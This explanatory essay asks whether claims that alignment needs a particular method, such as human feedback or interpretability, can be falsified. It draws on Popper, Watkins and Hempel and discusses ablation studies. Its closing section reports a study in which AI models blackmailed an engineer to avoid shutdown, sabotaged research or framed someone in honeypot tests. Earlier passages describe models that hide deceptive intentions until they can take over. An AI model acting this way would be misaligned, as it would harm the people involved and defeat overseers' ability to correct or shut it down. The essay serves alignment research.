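# Can we falsify claims that an alignment method is necessary for success?

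## What it means to say that alignment needs a given method

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers, users or society intend. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, and they often claim that alignment can't succeed without a particular one. This is a necessity claim. If it is true, a lab that skips the method will fail however well it does everything else. A false claim may lead the field to spend a lot of money and effort on a method it doesn't need.

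Claims like this come from quite different parts of the field. In 2022 Evan R. Murphy published an analysis of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Murphy thought it likely that "interpretability is necessary, or at least could be instrumentally very valuable" for solving alignment. He based much of his case on eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had collected in 2020. Murphy found that every one of them relied on tools for seeing inside the model.

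Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, that human feedback (people's judgements of what a model produces) is "critical for aligning AI systems to human values." *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues for value pluralism, the view that there are several values that cannot be reduced to one. It holds that alignment "cannot be conceived monolithically", and that training a model on people's average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and groups.

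These sentences differ more than they seem to. Murphy's "or at least" joins the claim that something is necessary to the weaker claim that it is very valuable. One good counterexample could refute the first claim, but no number of them would refute the second, since something can be very valuable without being necessary. "Critical" could mean either. The sentence about pluralism is at least as much about how to think about alignment as about how to achieve it.

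### Training a model and taking things out of it

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what text comes next. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes models at this stage as often erratic and bad at following instructions. So developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material.

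The best-known form of fine-tuning for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge which of a model's outputs are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs use RLHF. A related method, AI feedback, replaces or supplements the human judges with a model that follows a written set of principles, often called a constitution.

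Interpretability is different because it need not change the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as trying to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, which goes beyond watching its outputs. Researchers call methods that use only inputs and outputs black-box methods.

The obvious way to test whether a component matters is an ablation, which means removing the component and seeing what happens. Researchers can rerun training without one ingredient, or they can disable part of a trained model. RLHF shows why these two tests are not interchangeable. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that RLHF changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the model was not neutral before RLHF, since pretraining data carries its own norms and omissions. RLHF is therefore not the thin filter over a neutral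 core that people often picture. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that attackers can fairly easily remove the safety behaviour RLHF instils, by further fine-tuning or by pruning neurons, but the resulting model is not the one that would have existed without RLHF.

### Which results count against necessity

A component, such as human feedback, is necessary for alignment if alignment never occurs without it. A system either has the component or lacks it, and is either aligned or not, so there are four possible results.

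| | System is aligned | System is not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Component present** | Fits the necessity claim, but leaves open whether the system needed the component | Shows that the component is not sufficient; fits the necessity claim |
| **Component absent** | Contradicts the necessity claim | Fits the necessity claim, but doesn't prove it |

Only the bottom-left cell contradicts necessity. A system that belongs there is a counterexample system, provided the claim was about systems of that kind in the first place. (The systems, tasks and capability levels that a claim is about make up its scope.)

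The top-right cell causes the most confusion. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with RLHF and it turns out to flatter its users and tell them falsehoods they like. This shows that human feedback isn't sufficient for alignment, and critics may be right that RLHF doesn't work, but it is no evidence that alignment can do without human feedback. Similarly, wet logs can fail to burn in plenty of oxygen, but fire still needs oxygen. Murphy claims that interpretability is probably necessary but can't be a complete solution by itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that static value alignment alone is not enough for robust alignment. Someone could accept that argument and still think static value alignment is necessary.

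The two remaining cells support necessity less than they appear to. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview, describes the result that did most to make RLHF famous. Human labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. If labelers' preference is the measure of success, InstructGPT belongs in the top-left cell and GPT-3 in the bottom-right. The comparison is excellent evidence that human feedback helps, enough to outweigh a more than hundredfold difference in size. It is very little evidence that human feedback is necessary, because GPT-3 had neither human feedback nor anything that might have replaced it.

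Wide use of a method has a similar effect. If all the leading labs use RLHF, then nearly every well-made system is in the top row, and the bottom row has few entries because hardly anyone has tried to do without it. An empty bottom-left cell is evidence that the method is necessary only if people have made a serious effort to fill it. Murphy's eleven proposals don't belong in the table because they were plans, not systems. They show what people drawing up plans in 2020 expected to need.

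To use the table, everyone must also be able to tell when a component is absent. This is usually simple for interpretability but not for human feedback. Jain and colleagues remark that even when a model judges outputs by a constitution, people still have to write the rules. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, find people involved at nearly every stage: the annotators who rank outputs, the developers who decide what counts as good data, and the millions whose writing on the web was used in pretraining, mostly without their knowledge. If all of that is human feedback, no language model has ever lacked it, so the claim that alignment needs human feedback can't be refuted and is no longer a reason to use RLHF.

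### Four readings of "necessary"

Some papers use words like "crucial" or "must" without meaning strict necessity, and it would be unfair to hold them to that meaning. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) calls RLHF "crucial" for aligning language models with human values, but then uses model-generated preference data because human preference data is expensive and slow to collect. "Crucial" there means "important". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) says that pluralistic alignment becomes "particularly vital" when AI systems act as agents for several parties, but strict necessity doesn't come in degrees. When Ziems and colleagues write that human-centered methods "must be embedded" throughout development, they are making a claim about what developers ought to do, which no experiment can refute.

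That still leaves a good many claims that people do mean seriously. They can mean at least four things by them.

The most modest claim is that a component is *necessary for this recipe*, meaning that if it is removed and the rest of the training process is held fixed, the result is no longer aligned. An ablation tests this directly. If the same process without the component still produces an aligned model, the claim is false. The InstructGPT recipe may well need human feedback, since it consists largely of using human feedback.

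A much bolder claim is that the component is *necessary for every recipe*, so that no method could produce an aligned system without it. This is what people usually seem to mean when they say that alignment is impossible without X. A single aligned system built without the component would refute it. An ablation in which the model stays aligned therefore refutes both this claim and the modest one. But a failed ablation shows only that one recipe doesn't work without the component. Another recipe might replace it with a change to a stage of training that the experimenters didn't think to alter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data, long before any human ranks an output, and finds that this improves the alignment of the resulting model. The method complements later fine-tuning rather than replacing it, so it isn't a counterexample yet,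 but it does show that fine-tuning isn't the only stage where a substitute might be found.

A method can also be *necessary within a given budget or deadline*. For example, alignment without interpretability may be possible in principle, but perhaps no company could achieve it before a competitor released something dangerous. Murphy's analysis covers this sort of constraint under the term training competitiveness, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the process without losing that lead. *Alignment Pretraining* uses a related idea, the safety tax, which is the complexity a safety technique adds and the capability it removes. To refute a claim of this kind, a counterexample system has to be built within the budget and deadline. A system that took ten times the computing power, or arrived ten years late, would refute the claim that every recipe needs the method, but not the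 claim that the method is needed within those limits.

A budget claim can be true when somebody makes it and false a few years later, because methods get cheaper. A budget can also rule out a component. If human preference data is as expensive as *From General to Targeted Rewards* says, a lab with too little money may have to do without it. A budget claim with no stated budget or date is hard to test, because its defender can always say that the counterexample cost too much.

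On the last reading, a component may be *necessary to verify* that a system is aligned, whether or not it is needed to make the system aligned. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that to address the risks of misalignment "we will have to see inside AI models much more clearly" than is now possible. Much of his argument is about detection, although the quoted claim could also be about producing safe models. He argues that training might yield a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that nobody can catch it having such thoughts without seeing inside it. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) raises a similar concern that behavioural methods can leave deceptive reasoning in place, but it also notes that many interpretability methods produce explanations of a model without strong evidence that they are true. It is disputed whether interpretability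 detects such problems better than black-box testing does.

A way of checking alignment that gets the right answer without a given method would refute the claim that verification needs that method. For example, if black-box tests could reliably distinguish sound models from models in which researchers had deliberately planted a flaw, across the range of flaws that people worry about, then verification wouldn't need interpretability. An aligned model built without the method wouldn't refute the claim, because a model could be perfectly aligned, even by luck, without anyone being able to know it.

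The claim that human feedback is necessary can also be read as a claim about verification, which is close to what Jain and colleagues end up defending. They ask whether people will still be necessary for oversight once AI raters are better than human ones. They expect so, partly because people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. Even if an AI could predict what a panel of people would say, someone would have to check the predictions, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking some people. This seems a good argument that people are needed for checking, but it doesn't show that RLHF is needed for training.

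Their experiment shows how much work the standard of success does in any of these readings. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI rater got 87.7% right. Human raters, by majority vote, got 80.6%. When the researchers handed the people only those sentences about which the AI was unsure, the combination reached 89.3%, and when they also showed the people the evidence that the AI had found, it reached 91.3%. So are people necessary for this task? If the pass mark is 85%, no, because the AI clears it alone. If it is 90%, then the AI alone falls short and the best combination with people gets over the line. (The correct answers against which the researchers scored everyone came from human raters as well, which rather supports the point about verification.)

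### What counts as success

Choosing a pass mark for alignment is easier than agreeing on what to measure, because people often mean different things by the word. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish several meanings used in current machine learning research and argue that these meanings compete.

In the sense called Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. OpenAI used this sense when it said that InstructGPT was better aligned than GPT-3. In the sense called Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends, such as polarisation or discrimination. Takeover Avoidance comes from worries about future systems more capable than people. In this sense, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear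 is that it might conceal this until nobody could stop it.

The same system can be aligned in one sense and misaligned in another. A recommendation engine that maximises clicks, as its owners asked, succeeds at Task Reliability, but if it also gets its users addicted, it fails at Social Judiciousness. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users while teaching the model to hide its intentions, which would undermine Takeover Avoidance. Jha and colleagues argue that even reducing a model's factual errors, which hardly anyone would object to on social grounds, may worry people concerned about takeover if it comes without other safeguards, because it makes the model more competent. Other methods, such as filtering the training data, may serve several kinds of alignment at once.

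A result can therefore refute one version of a necessity claim without refuting another. Suppose a lab trains a chatbot without any human ratings, and it follows instructions as reliably as the best RLHF models. This refutes "Alignment needs human feedback" if alignment means Task Reliability. If it means Social Judiciousness, we don't know whether the claim is false until someone studies how the chatbot affects its users and other people. If it means Takeover Avoidance, good behaviour in a chat window doesn't settle the question, because a misaligned system waiting for a chance to take over would also behave well there. The person who made the claim can honestly say they had a different kind of alignment in mind, so it would have been better to specify which kind beforehand.

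The definition of alignment matters most for the claim that value pluralism is necessary, because people who disagree about pluralism often disagree about the goal rather than the means. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites an older definition on which AI systems should act as their operators intend. On that definition the claim looks false, since an operator may intend something entirely one-sided and get it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) instead treats pluralism as a requirement on how the system converses. When a user says something contested about values, the system must not simply mirror it back, and should be able to hold a different view under pressure. If alignment includes that requirement, a system without pluralism is misaligned by definition, so no counterexample is possible.

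Kazeev and Phan (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position*, propose a different test. They would train AI to a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only in matters such as language and convention and in value trade-offs that respect the floor. They think pluralism is dangerous as the main directive because some values people hold violate the floor. A system could meet this floor and still quietly go along with its users on every contested question above it. Kazeev and Phan might count that system as aligned despite its lack of pluralism in conversation, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* would count it as a clear failure.

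## When a single counterexample refutes the claim, and when it cannot

Suppose two researchers agree on which kind of alignment they are discussing. One believes it requires human feedback, and the other, a sceptic, wants to show that it doesn't. The sceptic seems to need only one counterexample, a system aligned in that sense without human feedback.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that statements about single cases can contradict a universal statement but never prove it. One black swan refutes "All swans are white", which no number of white swans could prove. "No system is aligned without human feedback" is also a universal statement, so one system aligned without human feedback would refute it.

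A thousand sightings of white swans support the claim that all swans are white even less than they seem to. In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, a 1957 paper in *Philosophy*, J. W. N. Watkins imagined questioning the keeper of a swannery. The useful question is whether the keeper has ever seen a swan that wasn't white, not how many white ones the keeper has seen. Supporting cases are just as easy to find for claims that an alignment method is necessary. If the claim is that success requires training with human feedback, every chatbot trained that way fits it, however the chatbot behaves. For Popper, evidence supports a theory only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute that theory.

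In practice, one contrary report rarely refutes a claim, because the observation may itself be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes this point in explaining why falsification is simple in logic but not in method. Popper's chapter *Falsifiability* requires a reproducible effect before a theory is rejected, and Watkins wanted a "trustworthy recipe for reproducing counter-evidence". A lab that announces a counterexample system should at least let outsiders test it, and preferably publish enough for them to build another. A system that came out aligned by luck would still refute the claim that alignment never occurs without X, but outsiders would have to test it repeatedly to rule out a measurement error.

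### A counterexample that nobody can finish checking

All this assumes that someone can examine a system and see that it is aligned, as one can see that a swan is black. They can if the standard of alignment is modest. But people who worry about AI takeover often want something stricter, a system that never does anything disastrous in any situation it might face.

It helps to write this out. Let s stand for a system within the scope of the claim and c for a situation. X(s) means that s has the component, and F(s, c) means that s fails in c. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is at least one", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and → "if … then". On the strict standard, a system s is aligned if

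∀c ¬F(s, c)

"X is necessary for alignment" means that no system without X is aligned, which comes to

∀s (¬X(s) → ∃c F(s, c))

In words, every system without X fails in some situation. To refute this, the sceptic has to establish

∃s (¬X(s) ∧ ∀c ¬F(s, c))

which means that some system without X fails in no situation at all. The sceptic still needs only one system, but what the sceptic has to show about that system is universal. Popper's asymmetry now works against the sceptic. A single failure disqualifies the system, and no number of passed tests can qualify it. The defender of the claim can always reply that the fatal situation is one nobody has tried yet.

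The strict standard has an odder consequence. Suppose every AI system fails somewhere, as today's language models probably do. Then no system counts as aligned, with or without human feedback, so the claim that alignment needs human feedback is true. By the same reasoning, any other condition is also necessary for alignment, whether it is interpretability or servers painted blue.

Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements, because they begin with "for all" and go on to "there exists some". He was attacking the view that every genuine statement is either true by virtue of its words or testable by observation, and he thought that some statements about the world are neither. He compared them to the claim that a house is haunted. A ghost-watcher who hears rustling and sees a moving shape has some confirmation of the claim, but one who sits up all night and notices nothing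 has not refuted it, since ghosts are often invisible.

Watkins's argument starts from plain statements of existence, such as "A mermaid exists". If the mermaid is said to be in a region that someone can search completely, they should expect to find her with probability 1. If they can search only a randomly chosen tenth of the region, the probability is 0.1. The probability shrinks as the region grows, and Watkins put it at precisely nil for an unbounded region. A statement that doesn't lead anyone to expect a particular observation can't conflict with any observation.

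An all-and-some statement implies an existence statement for every case it covers. Watkins's main example was "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". Each substance that dissolves is an instance of the statement, but a substance that hasn't dissolved doesn't refute it, because a chemist may still find a solvent that works. Nor can anyone verify the statement, since that would mean checking every substance there is. The strict claim that X is necessary has the same form: every system lacking X fails in some situation. If testers find a failure in another model without X, they have one more instance of the claim. If they find none, they have learned only that the model doesn't fail in the situations they tried.

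Watkins's argument is about unbounded domains, whereas a language model can receive only a finite number of different prompts, because it reads a limited amount of text at a time. But there are still too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10 to the power 4,699 prompts exactly 1,000 pieces long.

He thought such statements were still meaningful. "Every substance has a solvent" has real content because it contradicts the testable hypothesis "Gold is insoluble", and it gives anyone who believes it a reason to keep looking for something that dissolves gold. He even thought that pig-headedness sometimes helps science more than sensibly giving up. Someone convinced that every model trained without human feedback fails somewhere may well be the best person to look for those failures, but can't honestly present the conviction as a finding that has survived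 testing.

### The objections to Watkins

The solvent example came from Carl Hempel, who considered it a respectable empirical statement. In *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958), he replied to Watkins that some all-and-some statements are falsifiable, either alone or together with another hypothesis. For example, "For every x there is some y such that either x is P or y is Q", together with the hypothesis that nothing is Q, implies that everything is P, which one thing that isn't P would refute. Hempel also insisted that there could be evidence against the solvent statement. On his theory of confirmation, whatever would confirm the denial of a statement counts against the statement.

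Watkins answered in *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958) that he had already allowed for falsifiable cases. An all-and-some statement is testable if it specifies where to look. Hempel had cited the hypothesis that every elementary particle has an anti-particle. Watkins accepted it as science because, combined with a description of the apparatus, it had led physicists to expect certain events in the Berkeley accelerator about once an hour. He did not change his position on solvents. One observation of a substance dissolving proves that it is soluble, but no number of failed attempts proves that it is insoluble.

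Watkins seems to be right about proof but is less convincing about what to believe. His figure of zero for the mermaid depends on having no idea where in an unbounded region she might be, whereas people who test AI models have a fairly good idea of where models tend to fail. If they search all those places and find nothing, they should become less confident that a failure exists, even though they haven't refuted anything.

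Hempel's point about adding a second hypothesis is useful for alignment. Suppose a researcher holds that every model trained without human feedback fails somewhere, and also that any model that fails somewhere will fail at least one of a certain thousand tests. Together these imply that every model trained without human feedback fails at least one of the thousand tests. If such a model passes them all, at least one of the two hypotheses is false. The result doesn't show which, so a defender of human feedback will naturally blame the tests. Watkins quotes the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem on this problem, that an experiment can show that some assumption is wrong without showing which one.

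A more surprising objection came from economics. In *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, Mongin (1986) gave an all-and-some statement that three observations can refute, even though it sets no limits on where to look. The statement is a standard assumption that for every consumer there exists a continuous utility function that represents the consumer's preferences. (A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.) The three observations can rule out every such function, even though there are infinitely many.

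But suppose that a consumer strictly prefers tea to coffee, considers coffee at least as good as cocoa, and considers cocoa at least as good as tea. If V is the utility function, then

V(tea) > V(coffee) ≥ V(cocoa) ≥ V(tea)

so tea would need a higher number than itself. No function can manage that. The three choices dispose of every candidate at once, without anyone having to examine the candidates one by one.

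Mongin considered two explanations of why this works. One came from the economist Herbert Simon, who distinguished statements that some observable thing exists, such as a unicorn, from statements that some theoretical quantity exists, such as a constant k for which y = kx holds in all the data. Two data points with different ratios of y to x refute the statement about k, but no comparable observations can refute the statement that a unicorn exists. Mongin reversed the order of the quantifiers to show that this distinction isn't enough by itself. "For each data point there is some k for which y = kx" is also a statement about a theoretical quantity, but hardly any data could refute it.

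His own explanation was that "there exists" ranges over functions in the utility example, whereas in the solvent example it ranges over individual things. Naming the function turns the statement into an ordinary universal one, which observations can refute. The received view about all-and-some statements therefore still holds, as long as it isn't extended to statements about the existence of functions.

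The strict necessity claim is still hard to refute, because the situations in which an AI system might fail are more like solvents than utility functions, in that testers come across them one at a time. Mongin's example shows that a sceptic would need some fact about the system that excludes every possible failure at once, as the circle of choices excludes every utility function. A mathematical proof about the system could provide this. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small control program never opens a lift door between floors. It is far harder to prove that a large language model will never deceive anyone, and it isn't even clear how to state the theorem.

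### Three ways to make the claim testable

Watkins also described how to make an all-and-some statement testable, which is to specify the relation between the "all" and the "some" closely enough. He contrasted two such statements, "Everybody has a soul-mate" and "Everybody has a mother", where a mother is someone to whom the person was once joined by an umbilical cord. A man who fails to find his soul-mate hasn't refuted the first statement, because he had no directions for finding her. But anyone can trace a person's biography back to the start, and might in principle refute the second by discovering that the person began in a test tube and never had a cord.

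There are at least three ways to do this for alignment. The table applies each to the claim "Alignment needs human feedback". The numbers are illustrative, and "such a model" means a language model trained without human feedback.

| Repair | The claim rewritten | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed set of situations** | Every such model fails at least one of 500 scenarios published in advance. | One such model that passes all 500 |
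| **A tolerated failure rate** | Every such model misbehaves in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use. | One such model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower |
| **A named mechanism with a predicted sign** | Without people's ratings a model learns only what its written rules cover, so every such model misbehaves more often in cases the rules leave out than in cases they cover. | One such model that misbehaves no more often in the cases left out |

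If the necessity claim is limited to a fixed list of situations, testers can check every one and could therefore refute it. But passing 500 situations doesn't show that a model would pass a 501st, particularly if the developers trained it on the published ones. Ideally, the person who believes the necessity claim draws up the list, since that person has views about where the failures are and can't complain afterwards that the tests were too easy. The list can also stay secret until the developers have finished training, as long as the author of the claim can't alter it.

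Limiting the search can make an existence claim refutable, just as a list can. In Watkins's example of a researcher looking for a cure to a disease, nobody can refute "A cure exists", but "A cure exists that we could discover with three years' hard research" is false if three years' hard research turns up nothing. Similarly, someone could claim that twenty skilled testers will always find a failure within 1,000 hours. This is a harder test for the model than a fixed list, because the testers can adapt to what they see.

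A tolerated failure rate gets rid of "there is some situation" altogether. If r(s) is the probability that system s fails in a situation drawn at random from some stated source, and ε is the highest rate anyone will accept, the claim becomes

∀s (¬X(s) → r(s) > ε)

This is an ordinary universal statement, and one system with a low enough rate refutes it. Testers can only estimate the rate from a sample, which limits how low a rate they can establish. The rate also leaves out how serious each failure is. At 1 failure in 1,000, a model that holds ten million conversations a day misbehaves ten thousand times a day. Its developers may accept that if the misbehaviour is mild flattery, but they can't if it is helping someone build a weapon. A failure rate therefore suits Task Reliability much better than Takeover Avoidance, where a single failure might be irrecoverable.

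Naming a mechanism comes closest to what Watkins did with the umbilical cord. Someone who claims X is necessary has to explain why a system without X would go wrong, then predict the direction in which some measurement will differ. The table's prediction about written rules is an example. It says that D(s), the model's failure rate in cases the rules leave out minus its failure rate in cases they cover, is positive for every model trained without human feedback. Only the sign matters, so people don't have to agree on how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

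A prediction with the wrong sign refutes only the mechanism, since human feedback might still be necessary for some other reason. A prediction with the right sign doesn't prove that human feedback is necessary, because a model could do slightly worse in cases the rules don't cover and still be good enough everywhere.

Dul's *Theory*, a chapter of a book on finding and testing necessary conditions, provides a check on proposed mechanisms. Anyone who claims that X is necessary for Y should be able to explain why Y is absent when X is absent, why Y would disappear if X did, and why nothing else could compensate for the lack of X. Arguments for human feedback are usually strong on the first two points, because people know things about their own preferences that nobody has written down, and a model trained without their feedback might go wrong. The third point is harder because it requires an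 argument that no written principles, AI raters or better choice of training text could make up the difference. Without that argument, the mechanism supports only the weaker conclusion that human feedback helps.

### Rescuing a claim from its counterexamples

A determined defender can protect even a testable claim from any test. Popper conceded in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always call the results unreliable or say the discrepancy will disappear with further progress. In *Falsifiability* he listed the usual ways to avoid refutation: adding a convenient extra hypothesis, changing a definition, or casting doubt on the experimenter or the theorist. His remedy was for scientists to adopt, and stick to, methodological rules that don't protect any statement from falsification.

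Adding a hypothesis to save a theory from contrary evidence is sometimes good science. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They also calculated where the planet should be, which made the proposal testable, and observers found Neptune close to that place. Popper accepted an extra hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable.

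Necessity claims are especially easy to rescue from counterexamples in two ways, and Dul recommends both for improving a hypothesis. One is to narrow the scope. For example, the claim that people need to understand English to read a certain book fails if someone who doesn't understand English reads a translation. Dul responds by restricting the claim to people reading the original version.

This restriction seems fair because anyone can check which edition a person has before finding out whether they could read it, and because it explains why the exception occurred. The narrower claim could also still be refuted, since a reader with no English might get through the original with a translation app.

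Restricting the claim to "people who need English to read the book" would be quite different, because it would make the claim true but useless. An alignment claim can become useless in the same way, but more gradually. Suppose a lab aligns a small chatbot without human feedback, and a defender answers that the claim was really about systems that work unsupervised for days. This refinement is fair if the defender can explain why long unsupervised work makes the difference, and if somebody could build such a system without human feedback and test it. But if the lab does so, and the defender then restricts the claim to systems more capable than any that exist, and does this again whenever a new one appears, the claim no longer covers any system that anyone can examine.

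Popper's rule is too harsh if read literally. It would forbid any narrowing of a claim, because a narrower claim always rules out less. But a true narrow claim is worth more than a false broad one, and most broad claims about technology need some narrowing. Narrowing is acceptable as long as the person doing it admits that the broad claim was wrong.

The other way to escape a counterexample is to widen the component. Green apples aren't necessary for apple pie, since red ones work, so Dul replaces "green apple" with "apple". This is again an improvement, because the original claim was false and the new one is true. But the new claim is true only because of what "apple pie" means. A pie made without apples isn't an apple pie (Americans call the version made with crackers "mock apple pie"), so no pie could refute the claim.

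Widening the component is fair if a developer could leave out the wider version and still have a system to test. For example, "training on people's ratings" could reasonably widen to "training on people's ratings or their written corrections" if corrections turned out to do the same job, because a developer can leave out both. The broadest reading of "human feedback", which includes everything that people ever wrote, does not meet this condition.

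Both escapes shorten the list of systems that could refute the claim. Narrowing drops some systems from the scope, and widening counts some of the others as having X after all. Popper called the observations that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and counted a theory as falsifiable only if it has some. We can therefore test a revised necessity claim by asking whoever revised it to describe a system that someone could build and that would prove them wrong. If they can, the revision may be a good one, but if they can't, they are no longer making a falsifiable claim, even if the wording is the same.

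Dul mentions a third response, which is to keep the claim but tolerate a few exceptions, so that X is "typically" necessary for Y. This makes sense for someone studying countries or companies, where one odd case changes little, but much less sense for a technology, because engineers can copy the exception. If one recipe without human feedback works, labs will use it, even if forty-nine others fail.

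### Fixing the terms in advance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Popper's requirement that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". For necessity claims, this suggests that whoever makes the claim should write down, before anyone sees the results, which systems it covers, what counts as having the component, what counts as being aligned, and what result would make them withdraw it. A stranger must be able to apply each of these criteria without first knowing how the test came out.

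For human feedback, the statement might limit the claim to language models of up to 30 billion parameters. A model would have the component if its developers trained it, at any stage, on people's ratings of model outputs or on a reward model fitted to such ratings. Ratings that another model produced from written principles wouldn't count, even though people wrote the principles. A model would be aligned if it passed all 500 scenarios in a sealed list. The author would withdraw the claim if two teams from outside the developer's company tested the same model, one that lacks the component, and both found that it passed.

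People will disagree about whether these terms are too generous to the sceptic or too strict. The terms also leave open how to treat a rater that itself learned from human feedback. Such raters are common enough that the author should decide this before the test.

The author may still change the terms afterwards. Popper allowed changes of definition, but he required scientists to examine the modified theory again as if it were new. Here, that means recording the original claim as refuted and testing the revised one on systems its author hadn't seen when revising it. Otherwise the author can redefine the terms to exclude the old counterexample, and the revised claim will fit all the known cases by design.

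## Removing an ingredient from training

In the simplest training ablation, called leave-one-out, researchers train one model on the full recipe and another on the same recipe minus one ingredient, then run the same tests on both. Alignment tests usually measure a misalignment rate, which is the share of scenarios in which a model does something the researchers have defined as misaligned. A model then counts as aligned if its rate is below an agreed threshold.

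If m is the misalignment rate, the contribution of an ingredient C is

m(recipe without C) − m(full recipe)

Both terms are about the same recipe. Yeast contributes a great deal to an ordinary white loaf, which doesn't rise without it, but soda bread rises with baking soda instead.

In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) credit the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term "ablation" into engineering. Newell's reason for removing parts of a complex system was that even its designers often don't know what each part contributes. Hütten and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers now often use ablations to justify a design they have already chosen. Reviewers expect them too. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, between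 2023 and 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Of the 230 published ablations they collected, 41% removed something and 59% modified something instead.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes leaving one ingredient out, adding ingredients one at a time to a bare baseline, and swapping an ingredient for a simpler alternative. A swap that works is especially useful to a sceptic about necessity because it provides a substitute as well as a counterexample. All three designs differ from disabling part of a trained model, where the rest of the model has no chance to adjust.

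### The rewriting step in "Teaching Claude Why"

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own model, Claude. The researchers measured success with three "honeypot" evaluations, scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22% of the time on average.

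The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new transcripts under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and act transparently, and deleted the instructions before training. The resulting answers explained why Claude was declining, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With roughly 85 million tokens of such data (a token is a word or part of one), the rate fell to about 1%.

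Another dataset matched this with only 3 million tokens. In these "difficult advice" conversations it is the user who faces an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives advice. Anthropic produced them in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt.
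5. Generate a response under instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

The researchers then made versions of the dataset without step 4 and without step 6, and trained a model on each.

| Training data | Misalignment rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|
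| None beyond Claude Sonnet 4's original training | 22% |
| Declined temptations, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declined temptations with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Declined temptations with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | 2%, within the error bars |
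| Difficult advice without the response rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

Without the response rewrite, the dataset barely lowered Claude's rate, from 22% to 19%. Step 6 therefore appears necessary for getting a rate below, say, 5% with this recipe. It is less clear why the step matters, because removing it takes away both a second look at the response and a rereading of the constitution. The researchers could help separate the two effects by having Claude rewrite the responses without seeing the constitution.

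The stronger claim, that no recipe reaches 1% without the rewrite, is false. The 85-million-token dataset reached about 1% using responses produced with extra instructions and a filter, without a rewriting step. The rewrite was therefore necessary only within its own recipe. A defender could still claim that the rewrite is necessary when the dataset is limited to 3 million tokens, and nothing in the table contradicts that. They could also claim that alignment needs training responses with good ethical reasoning, whether those come from rewriting or from instructions. Broadening the component this way is fair, because developers can still test the claim by leaving such reasoning out. At 30 million tokens, including it lowered the score from 15% to 3%, though a much larger set of plain refusals might do better than 15%.

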